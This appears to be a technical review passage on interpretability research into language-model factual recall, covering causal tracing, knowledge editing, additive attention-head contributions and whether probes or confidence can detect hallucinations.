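Saynova and colleagues applied both earlier methods to each category. In the tracing experiments, they divided each restored probability by the amount the noise had removed, so that answers with high probabilities would not dominate the averages. The table gives the results for GPT-2 XL. The knockout figures are the largest falls in the answer's probability.

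| Category | Most important states in causal tracing | Attention to subject blocked | Attention to other words blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact recall | Subject's last token, middle MLP blocks | 80% | 15% to 45% |
| Heuristic recall | No position stands out | Little or no fall | 20% |
| Guesswork | Prompt's last token, late layers | 40% | 50% |
| Ordinary text | Prompt's last token, late layers | 7% | 50% |

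Only exact recall produced the clear peak that Meng and colleagues found. Tracing results for the two Llama models supported the same conclusions.

Next, Saynova and colleagues combined 330 prompts from exact recall, 340 from heuristic recall and 330 from guesswork. The average effect again peaked at the subject's last token, although two thirds of the prompts did not show this pattern on their own. If the effect at that position were 45% for exact recall and 5% for the rest, the average would be about 18%, still enough to form a peak. Saynova and colleagues acknowledge that their result does not prove that the earlier averages came from such a mixture. But Geva and colleagues' figure of 60% for blocked attention to the subject falls between the 80% for exact recall and the 40% for guesswork, as one would expect from a mixture of the two.

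The result for heuristic recall combines two kinds of cue. When the template suggested the answer, blocking attention to the subject made the answer more likely, which makes sense if the subject's name only interfered. When the name suggested the answer, blocking attention to it lowered the answer's probability only slightly. This is harder to explain, because the cue must come from the name. It may have reached the last token through the words in between, or through layers outside the blocked range.

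#### Classifying answers from tracing results

Saynova and colleagues also trained a small neural network to identify the category from the tracing results at the subject's first and last tokens and the prompt's last token. It was right 72% of the time for GPT-2 XL, 78% for the smaller Llama 2 model and 74% for the larger one. Guessing among the four categories would be right 25% of the time.

The classifier identified ordinary text most easily, which raises the average. Among 250 exact recall answers from GPT-2 XL, it labelled 180 correctly and 52 as heuristic recall. Of the 225 answers it labelled as exact recall, 180 (80%) were correctly labelled. This percentage could be much higher or lower in normal use, where the categories would not be equally common.

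The test may also have been too easy. The training and test sets together used 1,000 of the 1,322 exact recall prompts for GPT-2 XL, and those prompts cover only 191 facts. Unless the split put all wordings of a fact in the same set, the classifier had trained on most of the facts it was tested on.

### Recalled facts or familiar subjects

PRISM's exact recall prompts all concern well-known subjects, while its heuristic recall prompts all concern people, places and things that don't exist, so the categories differ in more than how the model reached its answer. A model has learned nothing specific about an invented person such as Serok Nuvrome, so its middle layers have little to add when they process his name. The peak in causal tracing may therefore indicate that the subject is familiar, whatever the model does with the information afterwards.

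A better comparison would use only familiar subjects. Poerner and colleagues give the example of Daniel Ceccaldi, a French actor whose native language BERT gave as Italian. Researchers could look for similar mistakes by GPT-2 XL about well-known people, then trace the wrong answers. If tracing still showed a peak at the last token of the name, the peak could not be evidence of exact recall. It is already doubtful evidence, because researchers have found wrong answers that depend on the subject's internal representation much as recalled facts do.

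PRISM also leaves out cases where a model could use either route or both. If a model knows where Lindgren was born and her name also suggests Sweden, the filters remove the prompt from the exact recall set. The prompt can't be in the heuristic recall set either, because Lindgren is a real person. The results therefore don't show which route a model uses for a known subject with a revealing name, or whether it uses both.

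The criteria also don't rule out co-occurrence. One of the exact recall prompts for GPT-2 XL is "Shibuya-kei, that was created in", which the model completes with "Japan". Shibuya-kei is a Japanese style of pop music, so text about it probably mentions Japan often. A model that had learned only this association would also give a correct and stable answer about a popular subject, with no detected cue. Rewording the question doesn't separate this association from knowledge of the fact, because the relation stays the same.

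Researchers can't tell from the position of the peak whether the model uses a link specific to birth. PRISM prompts begin with the subject, so the state at the subject's last token forms before the model processes the relation. For the same name, that state is identical whether the prompt asks about birth or about a country the person never visited. Researchers would have to change the relation and study the later steps, where the model combines information about the relation and the subject. Elazar and colleagues' anti-patterns would be suitable prompts for this.

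The filters for surface cues also miss some cues. Saynova and colleagues kept 8,352 of GPT-2 XL's confident answers about invented subjects as heuristic recall because they detected exactly one cue for each. They excluded another 1,771 for which they detected none. In these, the model associated the invented Nina Schopenhauer with philosophy, presumably because of Arthur Schopenhauer, and Adolphe Trudeau with Quebec. But when a similar undetected cue points to the right answer about a real and popular subject, the prompt will count as exact recall. The citizenship of Thomas Ong, one of their exact recall examples, may be such a case, because Ong is a common surname in Singapore.

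When Saynova and colleagues chose low-probability answers from each category, the prompt's last token became more important. Part of the contrast between categories may therefore reflect differences in the model's confidence.

### Partial cues that add up to the right answer

Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) found in *Summing Up The Facts* that several partial contributions can produce an answer together, whereas the comparison so far assumes that a model takes one route or another. They mainly studied Pythia-2.8b, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, using prompts such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of".

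A language model gives each possible next word a score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. Because each block adds its output to the hidden state, researchers can approximate a word's logit as a sum of contributions from different components. Chughtai and colleagues calculated these contributions at the last token and separated what each attention head took from the subject and from the relation. They found four kinds:

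- **Subject heads** attend to the subject and raise the scores of words associated with it, such as "Italy" and "Rome" for the Colosseum.
- **Relation heads** attend to the relation and raise many words of the right type, such as "Italy" and "Spain", almost regardless of the subject.
- **Mixed heads** attend to both and combine the two effects.
- **MLP blocks** raise many words that fit the relation, without favouring the correct one.

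Subject heads can also contribute irrelevant information. Given the prompt "Michael Jordan is from the country of", one of them still raises the score of "basketball".

Made-up scores show how the sum works:

| | Italy | Rome | Spain |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the subject | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| From the relation | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Probability among these three | 84% | 11% | 4% |

The subject alone gives Italy and Rome equal scores, and the relation alone gives Italy and Spain equal scores. Only Italy gets a high score from both. Chughtai and colleagues compare this to testing whether a number is divisible by 6. A network could add 1 for even numbers, add 1 for multiples of 3 and subtract 1.5 from the total. The result is positive only for multiples of 6, although no part of the network has memorised them.

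This makes exact and heuristic recall harder to distinguish. In the made-up example, no component stores the fact that the Colosseum's country is Italy. The subject's contribution could come from co-occurrence, and the relation's contribution resembles the template bias that Cao and colleagues found in BERT. The answer is still correct, and it depends on both the subject and the relation. It could also pass the PRISM filters, which test for one sufficient cue at a time, if neither the name nor the template is enough on its own to suggest Italy.

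A simple sum of the subject's and the relation's contributions should fail when a subject has two strong associations of the same type. Honolulu and Chicago are both cities associated with Barack Obama, so a relation contribution that raises the scores of all cities does not distinguish between them. If the subject's contribution is larger for Chicago, the model will give Chicago as his birthplace. Avoiding this error requires a component that responds to the combination of Obama and birth.

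Chughtai and colleagues found signs of such interaction. Some subject heads specialise in one category, such as sports, and the relation sometimes affects how strongly they attend to the subject. Even the part of the mixed heads' output that came from the relation words often favoured the correct answer, because information about the subject had already reached those positions. Interaction plays a larger role in Geva and colleagues' account, where the last token uses the relation to select an answer from the subject's state.

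The evidence for the additive account has limits. The dataset was small and hand-written, and an answer counted as correct if it was among the model's top ten. Splitting a score into contributions is also a calculation, not an intervention. The researchers did intervene on the main relation heads by patching their outputs, which did not reduce performance on average. This supports the claim that these heads pay little attention to the subject, though preliminary results suggested that the claim is less true in larger models.

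If contributions add up, it makes more sense to ask how much each one adds than which route the model took. A stored fact about Lindgren's birthplace, a general association between her and Sweden, the sound of her name and the template could each raise the score of "Sweden".

### Causal tracing in newer models

In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) repeated causal tracing on 17 models, including several newer types, with up to 14 billion parameters, using 100 correctly completed prompts. In most GPT and Llama models, the early MLP blocks at the subject's last token mattered most, as in the original work. In Qwen models, and in DeepSeek models built on Qwen, early attention blocks also had large effects.

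Choe and colleagues conclude that Qwen models store much of their factual knowledge in attention, but their two tests gave different results. Holding the most important attention layer at its corrupted values reduced the tracing effect by only 8% in Qwen-2.5-1.5B, while doing the same to an MLP layer reduced it by 84%. Setting the attention outputs of five consecutive layers to zero, however, had a substantial effect. They trust this second test more because information can travel around a single blocked attention layer.

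The second test also has problems. Early attention gathers the separate tokens of a name into the last one, so a model without it may fail to identify the subject, regardless of where it stores the facts. The outcome measure is also close to co-occurrence. It is the share of the model's top 50 words that resemble words from Wikipedia passages about the subject. Choe and colleagues describe these Wikipedia words as frequently co-occurring with the subject.

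*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) covers four models, including diffusion models, which generate text by filling in masked words over several steps instead of writing from left to right. All four had the familiar peak in early-to-middle MLP blocks at the subject's last token. Qwen and Dream, a diffusion model initialized from Qwen's parameters, also showed a smaller effect in early attention. This supports Choe and colleagues' finding that attention has a role in Qwen, but not their finding that it outweighs the MLP blocks. The peak was weaker in the diffusion models, which suggests that their recall is more spread out.

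*Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* (2026) examines mixture-of-experts models, which divide their MLP blocks into many experts and use only a few for each token. It tested Qwen3 and Mixtral on CounterFact prompts that compare a true answer with a chosen false one. In Mixtral, the interventions had effects across a broad band of middle layers. In Qwen3, they made the true answer more likely but never made it the model's top prediction. The paper cautions that its measurements don't identify where a model stores knowledge.

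These replications suggest that the subject's last token is important in many kinds of transformer. They did not sort the answers by how the model produced them, so they don't show whether the contrast Saynova and colleagues found also exists in newer models.

### Editing and the location of facts

Meng and colleagues supported their account of storage with a second kind of intervention. Their editing method, ROME, changes the parameters of one middle MLP block so that, for example, a model links the Space Needle with Paris instead of Seattle. In a test of 10,000 edits, GPT-2 XL gave the new answer 99.8% of the time. If tracing finds where a model stores a fact, edits should work best there.

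Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this prediction on 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly. For each fact and layer, they compared the tracing effect with the success of an edit, which they measured by

rewrite score = (P_after − P_before) / (1 − P_before)

P_before and P_after are the probabilities of the new, false answer before and after the edit. The correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was −0.13 at layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, and close to zero in most other layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing results raised this to only 94.8%.

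ROME succeeded so often that there was little variation to explain within a layer. Its average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other tested layer except the last. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and tasks, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Causal tracing explained at most an additional 3.2% of the variation. It explained the most when the edit had to make the model give the true answer despite noise in the subject's name, a task designed to resemble causal tracing.

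Hase and colleagues argue that causal tracing measures something different from editing, not that it is wrong. Tracing measures where hidden states carry information while the model processes a prompt, while editing tests where a change to the parameters can alter the answer. An association edited into one layer can override information that the model adds in others. Saynova and colleagues accept this argument and continue to use tracing to study recall.

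The reply is reasonable, but it weakens the original case for storage. If an edit can succeed almost anywhere, its success in a middle MLP block is not evidence that the model stored the old fact there. The reply also makes it more plausible that some of the old answers to Ju and colleagues' two-step questions came from facts the edits had left in place rather than from shortcuts.

#### More than one path to the same answer

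In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) propose an explanation for the mismatch between tracing and editing. They studied Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, each on 2,000 CounterFact prompts that the model completed correctly. For a prompt such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", they searched for a small set of layers that had to process her name for the model to answer "German". They skipped a layer by inserting states from the same prompt about Bill Gates, whose mother tongue is English. A layer was unnecessary if the model still answered "German".

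The paths Hochman and colleagues found averaged about six steps in Llama and eight in Qwen, counting the initial vector for the name. A third of Llama's paths and 79% of Qwen's skipped at least one layer. On average, the name needed no further processing after about layer 5 in Llama and layer 8 in Qwen. The researchers suggest that an edit works if it changes any necessary step on the path, even if the model stores the fact elsewhere.

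Extending the search into deeper layers revealed a different path to the same answer for 80% of the prompts in Llama and 83% in Qwen. These alternative paths were longer and ended around layer 14 in Llama and layer 18 in Qwen. The search covered only some combinations of layers, so other paths may exist. It is unclear whether the models use the alternative paths in normal operation or only when an intervention blocks the main one.

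Hochman and colleagues regard the two paths as equivalent ways to compute the same fact because both lead to the same word. But a model could reach many of the answers in CounterFact from a cue, and Angela Merkel's mother tongue may be one of them. The model could have learned that she speaks German, or it could infer this from her name or her association with Germany. The two paths to "German" might therefore both recall the fact, or one might recall it while the other infers it from a cue. Tracing the same paths for well-known people whose names suggest the wrong language would help distinguish these possibilities.

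## Whether confidence or internal signals reveal that an answer is correct

Tracing the paths behind an answer takes many runs of the model for each prompt, and researchers can't yet use it to reliably tell a recalled fact from an inferred one. Looking for a signal that tends to accompany correct answers takes less computation. One candidate is the model's confidence, measured by the probability it gives an answer or by how often it repeats the answer when asked again. Another is the output of a probe, a small classifier that researchers train to predict from a model's hidden states whether its answer is correct.

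Researchers usually evaluate these detectors by AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen correct answer higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect detector has an AUROC of 1.

### Evidence that models know more than they answer

In *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024), Orgad, Toker and colleagues trained probes on four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using ten datasets. They let the models answer in full sentences and found that the signal of correctness was strongest at the words that give the answer, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut. For Mistral-7B-Instruct on TriviaQA, a probe at that position scored 0.85, a probe at the end of the reply scored 0.71, and the best confidence measure scored 0.75. For Llama 3 8B Instruct, the probe's lead over confidence was smaller, at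 0.83 against 0.79.

They also sampled 30 answers to each question and used the probe to choose one. With Mistral-7B-Instruct, this raised accuracy by as much as 30 to 40 percentage points on some groups of questions where the model usually gave a wrong answer or gave no answer much more often than the others. The probe often selected a correct answer that the model rarely gave.

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, turned this observation into a definition. They take all the pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer to a question, and measure knowledge by

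K = pairs in which the correct answer scores higher / all pairs

The scores can come from the model's output probabilities or from a probe on its hidden states. Gekhman and colleagues say the model has hidden knowledge if the probe gives a higher K than any score based on the output.

One of their questions asks which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. Gemma 2 9B strongly preferred "BMW", which makes an engine called the B58. There were two correct answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four wrong ones, giving eight pairs of a correct and a wrong answer. The model's probabilities ranked three pairs correctly, so K was 0.375. When the researchers asked the model whether each answer was true, its replies ranked five pairs correctly. The probe ranked all eight correctly.

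The full study covered about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, with 1,000 sampled answers to each. On average, K was 40% higher for the probe than for the best output-based score, though the gap varied from 14% for Llama 3 8B to 57% for Gemma 2 9B. In 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. Choosing the sampled answer that the probe scored highest raised average accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%. When the researchers added the correct answer to the candidates wherever it was missing, accuracy reached 32.0%.

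Multiple-choice tests give similar results. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) trained one probe to identify the correct option and another to predict the option the model would choose. The first probe identified the correct option more often than the model did, and the second often predicted the model's choice with more than 90% accuracy. The hidden states therefore carried information about both the correct answer and the answer the model was about to give.

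Ranking answers to a single question is a demanding test, because the question's difficulty and its subject's fame are the same for every answer and so can't help a detector rank them. The wording of the answers still can. A probe that gave higher scores to answers resembling a word in the question would also rank the two Volvo answers first, and Poerner and colleagues found that most of LAMA's questions about manufacturers contain their own answer. This overlap can't explain the whole result, since Gekhman and colleagues also found a gap for record labels and authors, where names rarely reveal the answer.

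The probe's training examples may also have helped it. The correct ones were the model's most likely answers, and the wrong ones were sampled at a high temperature, which makes unlikely words more common. The probe could have learned to give lower scores to answers that look like odd samples.

### How much of the signal is already in the output

*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) argues that most supposedly hidden knowledge can be read from a model's output logits. On a verification task with exact labels, the difference between the logits for "yes" and "no" separated valid from invalid items with an AUROC of 0.887 to 0.980, without any training. A probe added 0.076 to the AUROC for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, but only 0.008 for one with 8 billion.

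The models still gave many wrong replies because their threshold was in the wrong place. Suppose the "yes" logit exceeds the "no" logit by 4 to 6 points for every valid item and by 1 to 3 points for every invalid one. The model will answer "yes" to everything, although a threshold of 3.5 would separate the two groups perfectly. Adjusting only the threshold closed most of the gap between how well the models' scores separated valid from invalid items and how accurate their replies were.

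For questions that models answer in their own words, the same researchers found that ten surface features of the answer predicted correctness at least as well as probes did on new data. This supports the concern that a probe can learn what correct answers tend to look like.

*Detection Without Correction* (2026) reports tests on seven models with 117 million to 7 billion parameters. In every model above 410 million parameters, output confidence detected errors better than the probes did. The apparent conflict with Orgad and colleagues may come from when the probes were applied. These probes could be used before the model had written anything, while Orgad and colleagues got their best results by probing at the words of the answer.

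In the same study, the researchers tried steering each model, which means pushing its hidden states in the direction that the probe associated with factual answers. This didn't produce factual answers in any of the seven models. A probe can therefore detect information that accompanies correct answers without identifying what causes the model to give them.

These replies dispute where the signal is and whether a probe is needed to read it, but they do not settle whether it tracks the truth of an answer or only whether the model has something stored about the subject. Orgad and colleagues found a hint of the answer when they sorted TriviaQA questions by the pattern of sampled answers. Their probes had an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.90 at identifying questions that drew many different answers, but only 0.59 to 0.67 at identifying questions on which a model gave the same wrong answer at least half the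 time. One would expect such repeated errors when a frequent association displaces a rarer fact, as in Zhang and colleagues' work on overshadowing.

### Wrong answers that depend on the subject

In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) studied such errors by sorting wrong answers according to how they arose. They use Barack Obama and Chicago as an example, but their test questions cover only people's fathers, mothers, spouses and dates of birth. They gave 12,293 prompts to each of two open models, LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B-v0.3.

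For every wrong answer, they blocked attention from the subject's name. In Geva and colleagues' account of recall, information about the subject reaches the end of the prompt through this attention. They then measured how much the model's next-word probabilities changed, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. If the change was larger than the average for correct answers, they called the error an associated hallucination, meaning that it depends strongly on the model's representation of the subject. They called the other errors unassociated hallucinations. LLaMA-3-8B gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated hallucinations and 7,381 unassociated ones.

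The model's hidden states for associated hallucinations were similar to those for correct answers. The subject's hidden states had about the same magnitude in both groups, but were up to 5% smaller in the middle layers for unassociated hallucinations. At the end of the prompt, the hidden states for associated hallucinations overlapped with those for correct answers, while those for unassociated hallucinations formed a separate cluster.

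Detectors therefore did well on one kind of error and poorly on the other. The table shows AUROC for LLaMA-3-8B. Each test had equal numbers of correct and wrong answers.

| Signal | Correct answers against associated hallucinations | Correct answers against unassociated hallucinations |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the subject's last token | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Probe on attention to the subject | 0.58 | 0.92 |
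| Probe on the prompt's last token | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Popularity of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 |

Asking the same question five times and checking whether the answers agreed did no better, scoring 0.62 for associated hallucinations and 0.84 for the rest. For Mistral, the best probe scored 0.63 and 0.92 respectively. Cheang and colleagues conclude that hidden states mainly show whether a model is recalling something about the subject, and carry little information about whether the result is true.

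They found the same contrast when they trained LLaMA-3-8B to decline questions it would get wrong. After training on unassociated hallucinations, the model refused 82% of new questions of that kind. It refused questions that had led to associated hallucinations and questions it had previously answered correctly at nearly the same rate, 28% and 29.5%. When trained on associated hallucinations instead, it refused only 33% of new questions of that kind.

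Associated hallucinations are a minority of the errors, about 16% for LLaMA-3-8B, which helps explain how a detector can score well on average and still miss them. They are more common for well-known people. Among the least popular subjects, measured by Wikipedia page views, 5% of answers were correct, 1% were associated hallucinations and 94% were unassociated ones. Among the most popular, the figures were 52%, 14% and 34%. Even if a filter removed every unassociated hallucination, about one in five of the remaining answers about the most popular subjects would be wrong.

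#### What the labels build into the result

The way Cheang and colleagues sorted errors guarantees some of the similarity between associated hallucinations and correct answers. They classed an error as an associated hallucination if blocking attention to the subject changed the output a lot, so it is unsurprising that information flowed strongly from the subject in these cases. They acknowledge this, and argue that their experiments corrupting other hidden states provide independent support. But much of what a hidden state at the subject's name contributes to the answer passes through the same attention they blocked to sort the errors, so if blocking that attention changes an answer, corrupting the hidden state will usually change it too.

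The threshold adds to the problem because it splits errors on a continuous scale into two groups. An error counts as an associated hallucination only if it depends on the subject more than the average correct answer does, and an error just below that average counts as unassociated.

Cheang and colleagues also inferred the association from the model's behaviour and didn't count how often the subject and the wrong answer appear together in training text, so an associated hallucination need not come from co-occurrence. A model asked for someone's father might produce a made-up name with the same surname. That answer would depend on the subject's name even if the model had learned nothing about the family. A model could also have learned a false statement about the person, or could give the mother's name when asked for the father's. These errors have different causes in training, and a detector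 that misses one kind might catch another.

Cheang and colleagues' label also doesn't match the distinction between exact and heuristic recall. When Saynova and colleagues blocked GPT-2 XL's attention to the names of invented people, which had suggested an answer, the probability of that answer fell only slightly. Under Cheang and colleagues' rule, such answers might count as unassociated even though the name prompted them.

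A low probe score is also hard to interpret because the correct answers are all in one group, however the model reached them. Suppose a probe could recognise exact recall perfectly but couldn't tell true associations from false ones. If 38% of the correct answers came from exact recall, the probe would rank those above every associated hallucination and the other 62% at chance. Its AUROC would be 0.38 + 0.62 × 0.5 = 0.69, the same as the best probe's on LLaMA-3-8B. The real proportions are unknown, so a low score could mean either that internal states don't distinguish facts from associations or that many of the correct answers were themselves associations.

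The popularity of the subject alone separated unassociated hallucinations from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.87, so a probe that scores 0.93 may mostly be detecting that the training data contained a lot of text about the person, rather than whether the answer is correct.

### Surnames that predict an answer

*When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* avoids the problem of unknown associations by creating them in profiles of 20,000 invented people. Each profile has a date of birth, birth city, university, major, employer and employer's city. With probability ρ, a person's surname determined an attribute, and otherwise the attribute was random. At ρ = 0 the surname gives no information about the attribute, and at ρ = 0.9 it predicts the attribute slightly more than 90% of the time.

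They trained small GPT-2-type models on texts about 10,000 of these people. To test detectors, they asked the models for the birthplaces of 2,000 people from the training text and 2,000 new people, created by changing the middle names of known ones. They counted any birthplace a model gave for a new person as a hallucination.

Some detectors, including confidence measures and probes on hidden states, worked well when ρ was zero, but their AUROC dropped sharply as ρ rose. The same thing happened when the researchers taught the invented people to SmolLM2-1.7B, a model that had already been trained on ordinary text. The models' answers about new people increasingly matched the attribute that the surname predicted, so the researchers could tell that the surname was responsible. Most detectors also got worse when the attribute was linked to the wording of the question instead of the surname.

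They then trained models with 100 million to 1 billion parameters to reply "I don't know" to questions about unknown people. As ρ rose, the models refused fewer of these questions and answered fewer questions about known people correctly. Larger models did no better. Nearly all of the drop in accuracy on known people came from refusals rather than a loss of memory, and the models gave hardly any wrong answers about these people.

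Because the researchers set ρ themselves, the experiment shows that a spurious association can cause detectors to fail. But it tests only whether a detector can tell familiar people from unfamiliar ones. A new person with an altered middle name has no true birthplace. If the researchers had drawn one by the same rule, a model that followed the surname at ρ = 0.9 would have been right about 90% of the time. Its confidence would have been justified, as it would be in guessing that Enrico Fermi was born in Italy. An answer that the researchers count as a hallucination can therefore be the best available guess.

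#### An argument from kernel regression

The same researchers give a mathematical reason to expect the failure. They analyse kernel regression, which predicts a new point's label from the labels of similar training points. Each label is +1 or −1. In one region, which represents a spurious correlation, a point's position predicts its label 99% of the time. In another, the labels are random, so a model can learn them only by memorising each point.

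The model's output is a number, and its distance from zero serves as confidence. Where the position favours +1, the average label is

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−1) = 0.98

Where it favours −1, the average is −0.98, and in the random region the average is zero. The researchers prove that, under certain conditions, a model can fit all its training points exactly while its outputs on new points approach these averages as the training set grows. Its confidence is then 1 for memorised points and about 0.98 for new points in the correlated region. Any fixed threshold below 0.98 accepts both.

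A model could avoid this by memorising every point separately and learning no general pattern. Detection would then be trivial, because the model would have almost no confidence about new points, but it would also be useless for them. The researchers extend the result to language models using theorems that treat very wide neural networks as a form of kernel regression, which only loosely describes the networks people use.

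The proof covers thresholds on confidence but not probes, which read more than the output. As in the experiment with surnames, the high confidence is appropriate, because a guess given a confidence of 0.98 is right 99% of the time. The theorem shows that confidence can't separate memory from inference, but the only errors that get past the threshold are the 1% of cases that are atypical.

### Confident errors on SimpleQA

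To see whether larger models behave similarly, the researchers behind the surname experiment gave the factual questions in SimpleQA to GPT-5, DeepSeek V3, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B-A3B. They asked each question ten times and took the most common answer. As a stand-in for ρ, they measured how much the Wikipedia articles mentioning things in the question overlap with those mentioning things in the answer:

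J = articles that mention both / articles that mention either

They sorted the answers into five groups by this overlap. In groups with more overlap, models rated their own confidence higher and repeated the same answer more often. For the two smaller open models, they could also test probes and measures based on output probabilities. All of these detectors did worse as the overlap increased, and most were barely better than chance in the top group.

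One question asks which academic society elected the computer scientist Sarita Vikram Adve in 2020. The model answered the Association for Computing Machinery, but the correct answer is the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. The overlap between "computer scientist" and the wrong answer is 0.0785, about eight times its overlap with the right one. The researchers suggest that the model relied on this general association. But Adve's own name also overlaps more with the wrong answer (0.0006) than with the right one (0.0002), so the error could have come from text about her in particular. The researchers could have tested their explanation simply by removing "computer scientist" from the question.

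The SimpleQA results are correlational because the researchers observed the overlap but did not manipulate it. Questions about things that often appear together may differ in other ways, such as how well known their subjects are. The published confidence averages also appear to combine correct and wrong answers. If answers with more overlap are more often correct, as Kang and Choi's counts would suggest, confidence should rise with overlap for that reason alone.

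The way the researchers formed the groups could also weaken the detectors. They calculated the overlap from the model's answer, so the top group contains only answers with strong associations, whether right or wrong. A detector that relies on weak associations has little to detect in that group. This fits the researchers' account of what detectors measure, but it doesn't show that the association caused the errors.

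### Reading the question instead of the model

A detector may also succeed without learning anything about the model whose answers it judges. Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, asked how well one can predict a model's errors from the question alone. If a model does well on science and poorly on history, a detector can score well by recognising the topic. The type of question can also help, because a model that guesses on a question with two options is right half the time. Faults in the answer key can help too. If the key lists only one of Daniel Bernoulli's fields, a model that names another will be marked wrong, and a detector can learn that answers to questions about people's fields are often marked wrong.

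To measure these shortcuts, Seo and colleagues used sBERT, a text encoder with 22.7 million parameters that turns a sentence into a vector. They trained a classifier to predict from this vector, without access to LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct, whether that model would answer correctly. The classifier scored 0.83 on facts from ParaRel, the collection that Nadkarni and colleagues also used. A probe on LLaMA's own hidden states scored 0.89, only about 0.06 higher.

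When Seo and colleagues tested the detectors on kinds of fact absent from their training data, the encoder's score fell to 0.58 and the probe's to 0.70. The probe lost much of its accuracy, but its lead over the encoder doubled to about 0.13. A 70-billion-parameter version of LLaMA showed a similar pattern. But on a dataset that requires longer answers, the probe's lead shrank from 0.15 to 0.07 in new domains.

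Seo and colleagues treat the probe's lead over the encoder as a measure of the model's awareness of its own knowledge. The subtraction assumes that information from the question and information from the model add up, which is a rough approximation when both often support the same prediction. For example, a model is more likely to have learned a fact if the question contains a famous name. The encoder can use the fame of a name it recognises, and the subtraction then removes this contribution from the model's measured awareness.

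They also found that the model's confidence was more useful when the prompt told the model to answer in one word. On ParaRel facts of a new kind, confidence scored 0.60 without this instruction and 0.73 with it. The higher score is slightly better than the probe's, and measuring confidence requires only the model's output.

#### Probing one model to predict another

Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, tried to reconcile the two sets of findings. They trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using either that model's hidden states or those of a different model that had read the same question. The models were Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. On factual questions, another model's states predicted correctness about as well as the model's own in two cases out of three.

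Ashuach and colleagues suggest that this result may reflect agreement between models rather than a lack of private information about their own knowledge. The models were right or wrong together on about 80% of the factual questions, so a sign that Gemma knows an answer is also a good sign that Llama does. The researchers therefore looked only at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On these questions, a model's own states had a small advantage of about 5% in all nine factual comparisons, but none in mathematics. The advantage appeared in the early-to-middle layers and grew in later ones, which fits the recall of facts specific to one model. A test with the larger Qwen-3-32B gave the same overall results.

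The size of the advantage is hard to interpret. The researchers trained the probes on all questions, where when one model succeeds, the other usually does too. On questions where the models disagree, any sign of the other model's success therefore pushes a probe toward the wrong prediction, which may account for part of the 5%. But this effect can occur only if hidden states carry information about a model's own success, so the result is still evidence that they do. It doesn't show whether that information concerns truth or only whether the model found something to recall.

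### Testing truth with the association held fixed

Both camps find that internal signals can separate answers based on something the model has learned from answers with little such basis. Both also find that consistent errors are the hardest to detect, and that detectors trained on one kind of question often fail on another. They disagree about whether hidden states can distinguish a true answer from a false one when both are equally strongly associated with their subjects. Gekhman and colleagues' results suggest that the hidden states would often indicate which is true, while Cheang and colleagues' results suggest that they would hardly distinguish the two.

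*When the Wrong Key Wins* (Tong, Bai and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on this point by changing the question and seeing how the model's answer changes. One question describes a musician who is associated with Warner Bros. Records but not with the All-Stars, and asks the model to choose between Eric Clapton and Rod Stewart. The correct answer is Stewart, because Clapton was associated with the All-Stars, but the model chose Clapton. Tong and colleagues suggest that the record label is more strongly associated with Clapton, although it fits both men.

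They tested this idea by hiding single keywords, such as an award or a university, in ScientistQA, a set of similar questions about scientists. Hiding one keyword changed the model's preference between the two candidates about as much for correct answers (0.50 on their scale) as for wrong ones (0.45). Strong dependence on an association therefore doesn't indicate an error, which agrees with what Cheang and colleagues found using a different method.

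The change in a model's answer after a keyword is hidden may better reveal whether the original answer was correct. Hiding the misleading keyword behind a wrong answer tends to shift the model towards the correct candidate, while hiding the keyword that supported a right answer tends to leave neither candidate clearly favoured. A detector based on this difference reached an AUROC of 0.910 on questions for which the models had demonstrated knowledge of the relevant facts. That is far above the scores for associated hallucinations, but the task is easier in one respect, because the detector compares two known candidates, one of which is correct, and a person asking an open question has no such list.

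Tong and colleagues also trained three models on facts about 50 pairs of fictional people and varied how often the text linked one of the shared facts to one person in the pair. The more often the text made this link, the more the models favoured that person. The effect ranged from small in Llama-3.2 to large in Ministral-3. Researchers can therefore set the strength of an association in a trained model, which a decisive test of probes would need.

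Such a test could use the same subject and the same answer with different relations. For Barack Obama, "Chicago" is correct as an earlier workplace and wrong as a birthplace. The subject's fame, the form of his name and the number of times he appears with Chicago are the same in both cases. A probe that measures only how strongly the subject and answer are associated should score about 0.5 on such pairs, while one that measures something closer to truth should score clearly higher.

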